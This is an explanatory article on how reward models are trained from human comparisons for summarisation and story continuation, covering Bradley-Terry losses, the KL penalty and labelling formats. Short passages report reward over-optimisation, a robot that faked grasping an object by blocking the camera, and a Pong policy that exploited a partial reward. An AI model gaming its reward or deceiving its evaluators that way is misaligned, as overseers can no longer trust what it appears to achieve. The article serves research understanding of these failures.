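# Training reward models from human labels for text continuation and summarisation

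## What a reward model is and where human labels enter

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a text written in response to it, and returns a single number estimating how good a human judge would find that text. Developers use this number to train a language model, adjusting the model so that its outputs score higher. The whole procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

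Some tasks can be scored by a program, which might check the answer to an arithmetic problem or run code against tests. No one has written such a scoring rule for a good summary of a news article or a vivid next sentence in a story. Training on human-written examples only partly solves this problem. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) points out that the standard training objective does not distinguish between inventing a fact and choosing a different synonym, and that it pushes a model to imitate the bad examples in the data along with the good ones.

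People can read two summaries and pick the better one. A reward model turns a limited number of such choices into a scoring rule that a computer can apply any number of times. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), each training run went through 2 million outputs, while the main models used only 5,000 to 60,000 human choices.

### Language models, policies and rewards

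A language model assigns probabilities to text. It works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words; GPT-2, the OpenAI model that Ziegler and colleagues used, has a vocabulary of 50,257 of them. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the probability of a whole passage is the product of these:

ρ(x₀ … xₙ₋₁) = ρ(x₀) · ρ(x₁ | x₀) · … · ρ(xₙ₋₁ | x₀ … xₙ₋₂)

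A program generates text by drawing a token from this distribution, appending it, and repeating. Given a fixed opening passage x, called the prompt, the model also defines a probability ρ(y | x) for every possible output y.

Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy, the rule that chooses actions, to make actions that lead to higher rewards more likely. Here the policy is the language model being trained, each token is an action, and there is a single reward, given when the output is complete. The experiments of 2019 and 2020 used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017). PPO alternates between sampling a batch of outputs from the current policy and making several passes of updates on that batch. It clips the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, so that pushing the ratio outside a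 narrow band, such as 0.8 to 1.2, does not improve the training objective.

### One Reddit post through the pipeline

Users of the discussion site Reddit often end a long post with a short summary headed "TL;DR", for "too long; didn't read". Stiennon and colleagues reproduce a post from Reddit's dating-advice forum in which a 20-year-old man asks what to bring and what to do on his first ever date, which is the next day. He met the girl at a festival a few days earlier, and they are going to cycle half an hour to the beach, but the weather is too poor for swimming.

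Before any labeller sees this post, the developers fine-tune a language model on Reddit posts and the summaries their authors wrote. They sample summaries from this supervised baseline and add candidates from other sources, including the author's own, which begins "First date after 3 years in a relationship, going to the beach, terrified", followed by questions about what to bring and do. The 6.7-billion-parameter supervised baseline produced "Going on a date with a girl I met a few days ago", followed by a mention of the beach and much the same questions. This summary is accurate but omits that the date is his first after a three-year relationship, which is the main reason he is asking.

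A labeller, a person paid to judge outputs, reads two candidate summaries of a post and picks the one that would more faithfully convey the post to someone who cannot read it. Each choice is called a comparison, and the reward model learns what counts as good only from these comparisons.

Next the developers fit the reward model. They copy the supervised baseline, add a new output layer that returns one number, and train the network on tens of thousands of comparisons so that the chosen summary tends to score above the rejected one. They then shift the scores so that the summaries written by the texts' own authors average zero. The most direct check on the fit is the reward model's accuracy, which is the share of held-out comparisons in which it gives the human-preferred summary the higher score.

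This stage needs no new human labels. The policy starts as another copy of the supervised baseline. It writes a summary, the reward model scores it, and PPO makes the tokens of high-scoring summaries more probable. For the beach post, the finished policy of the same size produced "Going on my first ever date tomorrow, cycling to the beach", then a request for tips and a mention of nerves and excitement. Stiennon and colleagues picked the post because it was short, so it illustrates the task but doesn't measure the average gain.

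The trained policy writes summaries unlike the ones labellers first compared, so the reward model's scores for them are less trustworthy. The developers therefore sample new summaries from the policy, collect new comparisons, refit the reward model and resume training. Real projects are less orderly than this. Stiennon and colleagues kept changing how they collected labels and trained models as the labels accumulated.

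### The KL penalty

Left to itself, PPO would push the policy toward whatever scores highest, including texts of a kind that no labeller ever judged. Both the 2019 and the 2020 experiments therefore subtract a penalty from the score. For prompt x and output y, with r for the reward model, π for the policy and ρ for the model it started from, the reward that PPO maximises is

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / ρ(y | x)]

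The constant β sets how heavily the model is penalised for drifting from the starting model. Suppose training has made a summary 20 times as probable as it was under the starting model. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, so with β = 0.1, the value Ziegler and colleagues used for news articles, the summary loses 0.3 points of reward. They had scaled the reward model so that its scores for the starting model's outputs had a standard deviation of 1, so a 0.3-point penalty is noticeable but modest. For Reddit posts they set β to 0.03, which made the penalty for the same drift less than a tenth of a point.

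Averaged over the policy's own outputs, the log ratio is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the policy from its starting model. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they diverge, and it is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. The KL penalty differs from PPO's clipping, which limits how far one update can move the policy from its previous version but not how far the policy can move over thousands of updates.

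The penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single output and keeps the outputs near the range where the reward model's training data make its scores meaningful. In the story-continuation tasks, it also helps define the task, because labellers judged only the style and Ziegler and colleagues relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

One can work out where the trade-off ends up. For a fixed prompt, the average of R equals a constant minus β times the KL divergence between π and a particular distribution, so the best possible policy is that distribution:

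π*(y | x) ∝ ρ(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

The optimal policy is the starting model with each output reweighted by its reward. If two outputs were equally probable at the start and one scores a point higher, the higher-scoring output becomes about 2.7 times as probable as the other with β = 1, and about 22,000 times as probable with β = 0.1. With a small β, the reward model's scores, including its errors, almost entirely determine the optimal policy's outputs. Actual training runs may stop well short of this optimum.

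A reward model can also be used without training the policy. Best-of-N sampling draws N outputs for the same prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Optimising strongly enough against the reward model, whether by training the policy or by best-of-N sampling, leads to over-optimisation, where the reward model's score still rises while true quality falls.

### Stories, Reddit posts and news articles

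BookCorpus, a dataset of novels, is one of three collections of text that recur in this research. For continuation, Ziegler and colleagues took excerpts of 32 to 64 tokens from it and had the policy add 24 tokens. Labellers chose the most "positive and happy" of four continuations or, in a separate task, the most "vividly descriptive". One excerpt ends with three people at the counter of a police station, where a senior constable is studying some papers. In one continuation from the untuned model, somebody asks to speak to the police officer. In one from the model tuned for positive sentiment, the constable stands up and smiles, pleased to see them.

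Bandy and Vincent (2021), in *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research*, traced BookCorpus to free, self-published e-books on the site Smashwords. Only 7,185 of its 11,038 book files are distinct books, and about 26% of the files are romance novels. A reward model for "vivid" continuations of BookCorpus therefore learns what labellers found vivid in self-published genre fiction, and it is unclear how well it judges other prose.

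The Reddit data come from *TL;DR* by Völske, Potthast and colleagues (2017), who noticed that Reddit users had produced a huge number of summaries by appending a TL;DR to their own posts. Webis (2017), the research group that hosts the dataset, puts it at about 4 million pairs of post and summary from 2006 to 2016. Stiennon and colleagues started with a version containing about 3 million posts and cut it to 123,169. They kept only posts from forums that a general reader can follow, with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens to reduce the chance of mistaking length for quality.

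The third collection, CNN/Daily Mail, pairs news articles with human-written summaries. A summary that comes with a dataset, whether a newsroom or a Reddit user wrote it, is called a reference summary. News articles tend to put the main facts first, so a summary that copies the first three sentences, known as lead-3, is hard to beat. Largely for this reason, Stiennon and colleagues trained on Reddit posts and kept the news articles to test whether the trained models transferred. Lead-3 is purely extractive, meaning that it copies sentences from the source, while an abstractive summary puts the content in new words.

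The usual automatic score for summaries is ROUGE, which counts the word sequences that a summary shares with a reference summary. It takes little compute, and researchers had used it directly as a reward for reinforcement learning since at least 2015. But ROUGE can score a wrong summary above a good paraphrase, because a summary that swaps the two sides in a dispute still shares nearly all its words with the correct one, while the paraphrase may share few.

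### From backflips to text

Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind developed the method for simulated robots and Atari video games before it was used on language (*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, 2017). A person watched two clips, each one or two seconds long, and marked one as better, both as equally good, or the pair as impossible to compare. A reward model fitted to these answers supplied the reward for the policy. Labelling, fitting and policy training ran at the same time.

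Their best-known example is a simulated hopping robot that learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took one person less than an hour. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the researchers also spent two hours writing a reward formula for the same trick by hand. The formula multiplied the robot's backward roll by a weighted sum that included its height and how far it slid, with weights such as 0.3 and 0.05. It produced a less elegant backflip. Across the experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the policy's interactions with its environment. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels for an Atari game cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, and the computing about $25.

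The same work explains two features of the later pipeline. The researchers asked for comparisons because people gave more consistent answers that way than with absolute scores. They also kept collecting labels throughout training, because policies trained on early labels alone could behave badly. In Pong, for example, the reward model sometimes captured only part of the goal, so the policy learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and kept up the same rally indefinitely.

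More labels do not help if the labeller misreads what is on the screen. One robot that was meant to grasp an object placed its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers fixed this by adding lines to the scene so that people could judge depth.

In 2019 Ziegler and colleagues, three of them from the 2017 team, applied the approach to language, using a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* describes every task as completion, which means producing the text Y that should follow some given text X. For a summary, X is the article plus the string "TL;DR:". They were motivated partly by safety, since it is easier to ask a person to judge by a criterion such as "don't lie" than to write that criterion as a formula.

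### Reward models in 2026

Much reinforcement learning of language models now uses rules where they exist, such as checking whether a mathematical answer matches the reference or whether code passes its tests. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) note in *Skywork-Reward-V2* that simple rules often cannot capture complex human preferences, and learned reward models are still used for these.

*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, September 2026) describes how Amazon researchers turned a raw open model with 106 billion parameters into an assistant in eight stages. Mathematics and programming come early, with rewards that are hard to game. RLHF comes last and deals with open-ended quality, which has no dependable automatic check. The researchers put it last because a learned reward is the easiest to exploit, and a late stage limits how long the policy trains against it.

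This last stage uses no new human labels. The team downloaded an open reward model, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, and ran it on 75,815 prompts from HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset, without using the dataset's labels for training. They used GRPO instead of PPO. GRPO is a related algorithm that compares each response with others sampled for the same prompt. They also reduced the scores of overly long responses, because responses had been growing longer without becoming more useful.

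Human judgement still enters the process, but at an earlier stage. To build the Skywork models, Liu and colleagues gathered 40 million preference pairs from public sources. Human annotators verified a small set of these, using search engines and language models as aids but making the final decisions themselves. Language models then labelled more pairs, using similar human-verified pairs as examples. Each time the current reward model disagreed with a human label, the team retrieved up to eight similar pairs for labelling. Eight rounds yielded about 1 million pairs. A second, fully automatic stage filtered the rest using the best reward model so far and another trained only on the human-verified pairs. This left 26 million pairs for training.

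A reused reward model keeps its weaknesses. Chang and colleagues tried more varied prompts from another dataset, HelpSteer3, and found that the reward model could not score the responses reliably; reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. With the HH-RLHF prompts, the stage raised the policy's win rate against an older GPT-4 model from 38.6% to 53.0% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard v2, a set of open-ended prompts. That is still below the 60.3% of GLM-4.5-Air, the original developer's assistant built from the same raw model. The benchmark's judge is a language model, so no person read Rufus-Air's responses to produce either the training signal or the win rate.

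## How choices between texts become a score

A labeller's choice shows which text they preferred but not by how much, while the reward model must give a single text a numerical score. A statistical model of choice connects the two. It assumes that every text has a hidden score and converts the scores of the competing texts into a probability for each possible choice. Training then adjusts the scores to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible.

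### From hidden scores to probabilities

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the standard model for pairs in 1952, and statisticians have used it to rank sports teams from match results. Each competitor has a positive strength, and its chance of beating an opponent is its share of their combined strength. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) writes each strength as exp(r), so that the score r can be any number, positive or negative. The chance that output i beats output j is then

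P(i beats j) = exp(rᵢ) / [exp(rᵢ) + exp(rⱼ)] = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The predicted chance that a labeller will prefer one text to another depends only on the gap between their scores. A gap of 0 gives a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The gap is the natural logarithm of the odds. For example, Stiennon and colleagues had discarded reference summaries that were too short or too long, and their reward model later scored these more than 0.5 lower on average than the ones they kept. A gap of 0.5 means odds of about 1.6 to 1, or a 62% chance, in favour of the higher-scoring summary.

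With more than two options, the chance of choosing output b is its share of the total strength. This function is called the softmax:

P(b is chosen) = exp(r_b) / Σᵢ exp(rᵢ)

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one derivation of the Bradley-Terry formula. It assumes that each output has a fixed true score, that each labeller perceives this score plus a personal error, and that the labeller picks whichever output then looks better. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a slightly lopsided bell curve, the difference between two errors follows a logistic distribution, which gives the Bradley-Terry formula. Normally distributed errors give a different model, which Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927. After rescaling, the two curves are nearly the same, so the choice between them makes little difference. *Learning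 Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) also derives Bradley-Terry, as a special case of a broader family of models.

### The two losses and a worked example

The loss is the quantity that training makes as small as possible. For pairs, Stiennon and colleagues used the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the labeller's choice, averaged over the dataset:

loss = −E[log σ(r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected))]

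Ziegler and colleagues asked labellers for the best of four outputs, so their loss has a softmax over four scores:

loss = −E[log (exp(r(x, y_b)) / Σᵢ exp(r(x, yᵢ)))]

Their paper prints this equation without the minus sign. Minimising the printed version would make the chosen output as improbable as possible, so the equation needs the sign.

Suppose a reward model gives four continuations of a story the scores 1.2, 0.4, −0.3 and 0.1, and a labeller picks the first. The model's predicted probability for that choice is about 0.50, so the loss, which is the negative log of that probability, is about 0.70. A model that scored all four equally would have a loss of log 4, about 1.39. The gradient of the loss with respect to each score is the predicted probability of that continuation, with 1 subtracted for the one the labeller chose.

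| Continuation | Score | Probability of being chosen | Gradient if the first is chosen | Gradient if the third is chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.2 | 0.50 | −0.50 | +0.50 |
| Second | 0.4 | 0.22 | +0.22 | +0.22 |
| Third | −0.3 | 0.11 | +0.11 | −0.89 |
| Fourth | 0.1 | 0.17 | +0.17 | +0.17 |

Training moves each score against its gradient, so the first continuation's score rises and the other three fall. The second falls most because it had the next-highest score. If the labeller had instead picked the third continuation, the loss would have been about 2.2 and the gradient on the chosen score would have had a magnitude of 0.89. Choices to which the model gave a low probability change the scores more than choices to which it gave a high one, even when the labeller chose by mistake.

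If a labeller had seen only the first two continuations, the reward gap of 0.8 would have given the first a 69% chance of being chosen. If the labeller had chosen it, the loss would have been 0.37, with gradients of −0.31 for the first reward and +0.31 for the second. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes this kind of training as logistic regression on reward differences.

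The loss also implies a limit on a reward model's measured accuracy. If the true scores of two summaries differ by 0.2, labellers who choose as the loss assumes will pick the better one 55% of the time. Even a reward model that gave the true scores would therefore agree with them on 55% of such pairs.

### Why the zero point is a convention

The gradients in each column of the table add up to zero because adding the same constant to all four scores doesn't change the loss. If every score rose by 5, every exponential would grow by the same factor, which would cancel and leave the probabilities unchanged. The constant can differ between prompts. Labellers never compare summaries of different Reddit posts, so their choices cannot show whether one post's summaries should score higher overall than another's.

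This freedom does not change the optimal policy, because a constant added to every score for a prompt cancels there too. It matters when developers combine the score with a reward set separately. Ziegler and colleagues replaced the reward model's score with a fixed reward of −1 for continuations with no full stop between their 16th and 24th tokens, and for summaries with no line break between their 55th and 75th tokens. If the reward model had scored ordinary continuations at around −5, a reward of −1 would have encouraged the continuations it was meant to discourage.

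They prevented this by normalising the reward model to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the starting model's outputs. The fixed reward was then one standard deviation below the average reward for those outputs. When they collected labels during policy training, they refitted the reward model 19 times after the initial fit, each time with a new random output layer. Normalising kept the reward on the same scale across these refits. Otherwise, the same KL coefficient β could have imposed a strong penalty relative to the reward after one refit and a weak one after the next.

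Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores so that the reference summaries average zero. A positive score therefore means that the reward model rates a summary above the average reference summary. The shift doesn't change the difference between two scores, which still gives the predicted log odds that a labeller prefers one summary to the other. The 2019 normalisation also rescaled the scores, so a difference of 1 means one standard deviation, and one must undo the scaling to recover the log odds.

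Both methods apply one correction to the whole dataset, so neither determines how scores for different prompts compare. With Ziegler and colleagues' normalisation, continuations of a particular excerpt could still have typically scored −2, and a badly ended continuation of that excerpt would then have received an unusually good reward.

### The network and the training recipe

The reward model starts as a copy of a language model because judging a summary requires understanding it. At each position in a text, GPT-2's last layer produces a list of numbers (1,280 in the version Ziegler and colleagues used). A language model uses this list to predict the next token. The reward model instead feeds it to a linear head, which multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results to give the score. The head's weights start out random, while the rest of the network starts with the weights learned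 from predicting text. Training then adjusts all the weights.

| | Ziegler and colleagues | Stiennon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting network | The language model before reinforcement learning, 774 million parameters | The supervised baseline, 1.3 or 6.7 billion parameters |
| Passes through the labels | One | One |
| Comparisons per update | 8 for continuations, 32 for summaries | 64 |
| Learning rate | 0.0000177 | 0.000015 for the smaller model, 0.000005 for the larger |
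| Normalisation | Mean 0 and variance 1 over the starting model's outputs | Reference summaries at mean 0 |

These training runs are short. One pass through 5,000 choices between continuations takes 625 updates, and one pass through 60,000 choices between summaries takes 1,875. Ziegler and colleagues stopped after one pass to avoid overfitting, in which a network memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones.

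With so few updates, the result depends partly on chance. Stiennon and colleagues found that the order of the data and the random starting weights of the head both affected it. They tried at least seven learning rates and between three and ten random seeds, then kept the reward model that did best on part of the validation set, counting only comparisons in which the labeller had been fairly confident. Choosing the best of several runs tends to make the chosen model's score on that same data slightly too high.

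### Why the reward model and policy do not share weights

The policy and the reward model start as copies of one language model, so training them separately seems wasteful. Ziegler and colleagues tried a single network with two heads, one writing text and one scoring it. The heads could have shared most of their computation, and practice at writing might have improved the scoring. A reward model that improved along with the policy might also have been harder to exploit.

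The researchers tried several times to use one network for both the reward model and the policy, but couldn't make it work. They blamed the imbalance between the reward model's labels, at most 60,000, and the policy's 2 million training outputs. PPO also made four passes over each batch of outputs. Keeping the shared network good at scoring through all those policy updates would have required repeating the labels many times, and the reward model would have overfitted to them.

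They gave no measurements for the failed attempts and did not test this explanation separately. It is plausible, and it explains why they started each new reward model from the original language model rather than the latest policy.

Stiennon and colleagues also used a separate network for PPO's value function, which estimates partway through a text what reward the finished text will get. If the value function and the policy had shared weights, updates to the value function could have partly destroyed the policy's language skills early in training. The value function's weights started as a copy of the reward model's.

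### What the formula takes for granted

The softmax formula assumes, among other things, that each output has one true score, the same for all labellers, and that labellers depart from it only by random error. *From Approximation to Emergence* advises treating Bradley-Terry as a local approximation to a complex feedback process.

The formula also assumes that the reliability of a choice depends only on the gap in scores. Two summaries might be identical except that one names the wrong city, while two others share hardly a sentence. If both pairs have a gap of 1, the formula predicts that labellers will choose the better summary 73% of the time in each. In practice, the first pair may be much easier to judge, because a labeller only has to check one word.

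The same assumption limits how the model can represent disagreement. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that Bradley-Terry can represent it only by shrinking the gap between the two scores. A 90–10 split between labellers corresponds to a gap of 2.2, and a 60–40 split to a gap of 0.4. An even split gives a gap of zero, whether the labellers were indifferent or belonged to two camps with strong, opposite views.

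Using a softmax for best-of-four choices also requires assuming that a third option doesn't change the odds between the other two. Suppose labellers split evenly between a funny continuation and a tender one. If we add a near-copy of the tender one with the same score, the softmax lowers the funny one's chance from 50% to 33%. Real labellers would probably still choose the funny one about half the time. This could affect the 2019 data, because all four options often came from the same policy and some may have been near-duplicates.

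Scores also rule out cycles. If A scores above B and B above C, then A must score above C. Yet a group's majority preferences can form a cycle even when every member is consistent. Suppose one labeller ranks three summaries A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Bradley-Terry's best fit gives all three summaries the same score and predicts an even chance for every pair, although the labellers split two to one on each. Sun and colleagues credit Munos and colleagues with raising this problem for reward modelling in 2023.

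### When labellers apply different criteria

Mixed criteria can distort a reward model even without a cycle. Suppose the Reddit post about the beach date has three summaries. Summary A covers everything but gets one detail wrong. Summary B is accurate but leaves out the writer's nerves. Summary C is accurate and says almost nothing. Labellers who care most about coverage supply 60% of the choices and rank the summaries A, B, C. Labellers who won't accept an error supply the other 40% and rank them B, C, A.

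Suppose text A beats text B in 60% of comparisons and text C in 60%, while B beats C every time. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to these results, with C's score set to 0, gives A a score of about 1.24 and B about 1.55. The model ranks B first and predicts that A beats B 42% of the time, when the actual rate is 60%.

This happens because training stops when the gradient on every score is zero, which means that each summary's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. A summary with a higher score has more predicted wins against the other summaries, so the ranking by score matches the ranking by average win rate. B wins 70% of its comparisons on average and A wins 60%, so B gets the higher score.

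Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved this result in general. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a labeller's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the labeller's identity or criteria. With hidden context, the fitted scores rank outputs by their average chance of beating the alternatives. This ranking is the same as that of the Borda count, a voting rule that gives candidates points according to their place on each ballot. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn evenly from all the alternatives, and scores that can take any value. A neural network trained on a few tens of thousands of unevenly sampled comparisons will match the Borda ranking only roughly.

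The ranking can therefore depend on which other outputs the developers included. Without C, A would come first, even though nobody had changed their mind about A or B. The Borda count also rewards strategic voting. If the labellers who favour coverage falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would win.

Win rates also leave out how strongly people prefer one text to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot that advises American high-school students on college admissions and asks them whether they want to see information about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. Most users are well off and would rather see something else. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of value from seeing the information, while the other 20% gain 10. Showing it adds 1.2 units of value per user on average, but it wins only 20% of comparisons, so the reward model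 scores it lower than the alternative.

They also tested the theory on simulated data in which each option was a number between 0 and 1. Options below 0.8 were always worth their own value. The rest had an equal chance of being worth twice their value or nothing, depending on a variable hidden from the model. An option at 0.9 is therefore worth 0.9 on average, but it has the same Borda count as an option that is always worth 0.4. Their scores closely followed the Borda count and differed from the average value.

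The fitted scores still rank outputs by their average value if the errors caused by hidden context are independent and have the same distribution for every output, under mild conditions on the shape of that distribution. Ordinary carelessness may come close to meeting these conditions. The ranking can be wrong when people disagree much more about some outputs than about others, as they might about a summary that is thorough but slightly wrong.

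The same researchers looked for the effect in HH-RLHF, a public dataset of chatbot conversations. Labellers chose the more helpful response in half of its comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and a third on both, then tested all three on pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful response higher in 52.4% of pairs, the one trained on harmlessness in 3.7%, and the combined model in 25.1%.

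The researchers then trained models that predict a range of possible scores for each response. One version predicts an average and a spread. When it was trained on the helpfulness and harmlessness data separately, the text of the responses accounted for 89% and 77% of the variation in its scores. For the combined data this fell to 53%, which suggests that the method had detected the mixture without labels showing which dataset each comparison came from. Another version preferred harmful responses less often, 13.4% of the time, when the researchers judged each response by the low end of its range. That version was right about 66.2% of the helpfulness comparisons, compared with 68.2% for the standard combined model. Both versions preferred harmful responses more often than the standard model until the researchers used the low-end scores, so predicting a range did not help by itself.

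### Whether Bradley-Terry is needed at all

Bradley-Terry was designed for tournaments in which each competitor plays many matches. Sun and colleagues contrast this with reward modelling. In one public ranking of chatbots, 130 models took part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model, whereas a typical summary in a reward model's training data appears in only one. If every output's score had to be estimated separately, there would be far too little data.

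A reward model avoids this problem by computing scores from features of the text instead of estimating each score separately, so what it learns from one summary carries over to similar ones. Sports statisticians do the same when they predict a new team's strength from its line-up or budget. Sun and colleagues proved that, with enough comparisons, a neural network trained this way recovers the true differences in score. Their proof assumes a smooth true reward and a fixed numerical representation of each text. In the 2019 and 2020 experiments, training also changed the representation, so the proof does not directly apply to them.

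The proof also gives a reason to compare outputs of similar quality. A 99% chance of winning corresponds to a score gap of 4.6, and a 99.9% chance to a gap of 6.9. Telling these two gaps apart takes many comparisons, because the weaker output almost never wins in either case.

Sun and colleagues also argue that developers need only the right order, not accurate probabilities. Their alternative ignores how outputs were paired, labels each one as a winner or a loser, and trains an ordinary classifier to predict that label. The classifier's output before its conversion to a probability serves as the score. This score reflects an output's chance of beating a typical opponent. With randomly chosen opponents, it would estimate much the same win rate that determines the Bradley-Terry ranking when labellers disagree. Sun and colleagues report that such classifiers worked well in a study of more than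 12,000 training runs, covering six language models and two datasets.

Best-of-N sampling depends only on the order of the scores, because it picks the highest-scoring output, but training a policy with a KL penalty also depends on their spacing. If three outputs have scores of 0, 1 and 2, were equally probable at the start, and β is 1, the ideal policy writes the top output about 2.7 times as often as the second. If the top score is raised to 10, best-of-N still picks the same output, but the ideal policy now writes it about 8,100 times as often as the second. A classifier that gets only the order right could therefore lead to a very different policy.

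Sun and colleagues also question comparing only outputs for the same prompt. Outputs for different prompts tend to differ more in quality, so labellers should choose correctly more often. Comparing them would also show how scores for different prompts relate, which same-prompt comparisons can't do. However, some of the extra difference comes from the prompts, and a policy can't choose its prompt. If a labeller prefers a good summary of a clear post to a poor summary of a rambling one, the reward model may learn to score the post as well as the summary.

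### What comparisons alone cannot determine

Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved a stronger negative result. When hidden context affects the choices, no method that uses only comparisons can always rank outputs by their average value to labellers, even with unlimited data. This is because the choices don't record how strongly labellers feel. In principle, regression on numerical ratings does recover the average.

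Predicting a spread for each output does not solve this problem and adds another. Fang and colleagues examined a model in which the quality people perceive in an output follows a normal distribution with its own mean and standard deviation. If every mean and standard deviation doubles, the chance of each choice stays the same, so the unit of measurement is as arbitrary as the zero point. Bradley-Terry avoids the second problem only because it fixes the amount of noise in advance.

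They fix this by adding two yes-or-no judgements about single outputs, for example whether a summary is at least acceptable and whether it is good. These anchors set the scale, as the freezing and boiling points of water do for temperature. Let the threshold for "acceptable" be 0 and the threshold for "good" be 1. If 84% of people would call a summary acceptable and 50% would call it good, its mean is 1 and its standard deviation is 1. If only 69% would call another summary acceptable but 50% would still call it good, its mean is also 1, but its standard deviation is 2. People disagree more about the second summary, and the anchors make it possible to measure that disagreement separately from average quality.

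This is exact only if the normal model is right. Under that model, people's reactions to the two outputs in a pair are independent, but a labeller who cares about accuracy will judge both on accuracy.

Anchors improved accuracy on RewardBench, a widely used benchmark of response pairs. Fang and colleagues trained reward models with 3 billion parameters on MultiPref, a dataset in which several annotators judged each pair. On RewardBench, plain Bradley-Terry was 71.7% accurate and the normal model without anchors 73.2%. With anchors, accuracy was between 78.4% and 82.1%. But on a second benchmark, PPE-P, one anchored model scored 58.2%, slightly below the 59.3% of plain Bradley-Terry.

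The anchor labels in these experiments came from an existing reward model or from large language models acting as judges, not from people. Some of the improvement may therefore come from what those stronger models had learned about good responses rather than from fixing the scale. Testing human anchor labels against the same number of extra human comparisons would help separate the two explanations.

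## What labellers are asked: ratings, pairs, best of four, written critiques

Developers can ask a labeller to grade one text, pick the best of several, or explain in writing what is wrong with a text. This choice determines how much the labeller must read, how much information the label can contain, and which loss functions developers can use to train on it.

| Format | The labeller's answer | What developers store | Usual route into training |
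|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | A grade for one text, such as 1 to 7 | The text and its grade | Regression, in which the reward model learns to predict the grade |
| Pair | The better of two texts, sometimes with a degree of preference | The winner, the loser and any degree | Bradley-Terry loss |
| Best of four | The best text | All four texts and the position of the winner | Softmax loss over four scores |
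| Ranking | An order for several texts | Every pair that the order implies | Bradley-Terry loss, averaged over the pairs |
| Critique | Reasons in words | The written text | Predicting the critique word by word |

### The instructions of 2019

For the sentiment task, Ziegler and colleagues asked labellers to consider the moods of the characters and the narrator, and the mood the events implied. They told labellers to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive continuations as strongly negative and never to choose them, even if they were cheerful.

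A programming mistake showed that the reward model had learned this rule well. It reversed the sign of the reward, so training favoured the continuations labellers liked least. It also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, which kept the text fluent. The policy soon wrote nothing but sexually explicit continuations, even for innocent excerpts. The researchers were asleep during the run, so they noticed only after it had finished.

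For the descriptiveness task, labellers judged how many physical details a continuation included and how vivid they were. The best continuations gave a strong sense of how a scene looked, sounded or smelled. Details about abstract facts did not count. Neither set of instructions mentioned plot or grammar.

The instructions for summaries were equally short. A good summary was useful, stated the important points accurately and made sense on its own. A bad one included information that was not in the source. For news articles, a summary was also bad if it contained a quotation that did not appear word for word in the article. The instructions did not mention length or whether a summary should paraphrase the source.

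Labellers for the continuation tasks also learned from about 50 comparisons that the researchers had labelled, so the written instructions only partly define these tasks.

### Why the 2019 team gave up ratings

Ziegler and colleagues first asked labellers for ratings from 1 to 10. A rating can be more informative than a choice, but the ratings caused several problems.

Good labellers used the rating scale differently. Two people might agree on the order of three summaries, yet one rates them 8, 7 and 6 while the other rates them 9, 5 and 2. Before a reward model can learn from both, the developers must convert their ratings to a common scale. People are not perfectly consistent, so the conversion is approximate.

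Ratings also made careless work hard to detect. Scale AI, the company that supplied the labellers, mixed in test questions that several trusted labellers had answered the same way, and removed freelancers who did badly on them. If most of the correct ratings are 7 or 8, someone who answers 7 every time without reading will often pass. When the task is instead to pick the best of four shuffled texts, someone who always picks the first will be right only about a quarter of the time.

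The third problem was that ratings drifted during training as the policy changed and labellers got used to its new outputs. Labellers might have given a summary a 7 at the start but a 5 later, once they had seen better ones. A reward model trained on both ratings would have had different targets for equally good text.

A comparison avoids much of this, because one person judges all the options together by the same standard. Like Christiano and colleagues in 2017, the researchers found that people struggled to give consistent absolute scores, and in tests on synthetic tasks comparisons were almost as useful as scores. But a labeller who picks the best of four bad summaries cannot report that all four are bad.

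### What a label costs in reading

Ziegler and colleagues offered four options rather than two to get more out of each prompt a labeller read. They cut Reddit posts to 500 tokens and allowed summaries of up to 75. At these maximum lengths, a labeller reads 650 tokens to compare a pair and 800 to choose the best of four.

Information theory gives an upper limit on what each answer can reveal. If all the options are equally likely, a choice between two carries one bit of information, a choice among four carries two bits, and a choice among n carries log₂ n bits.

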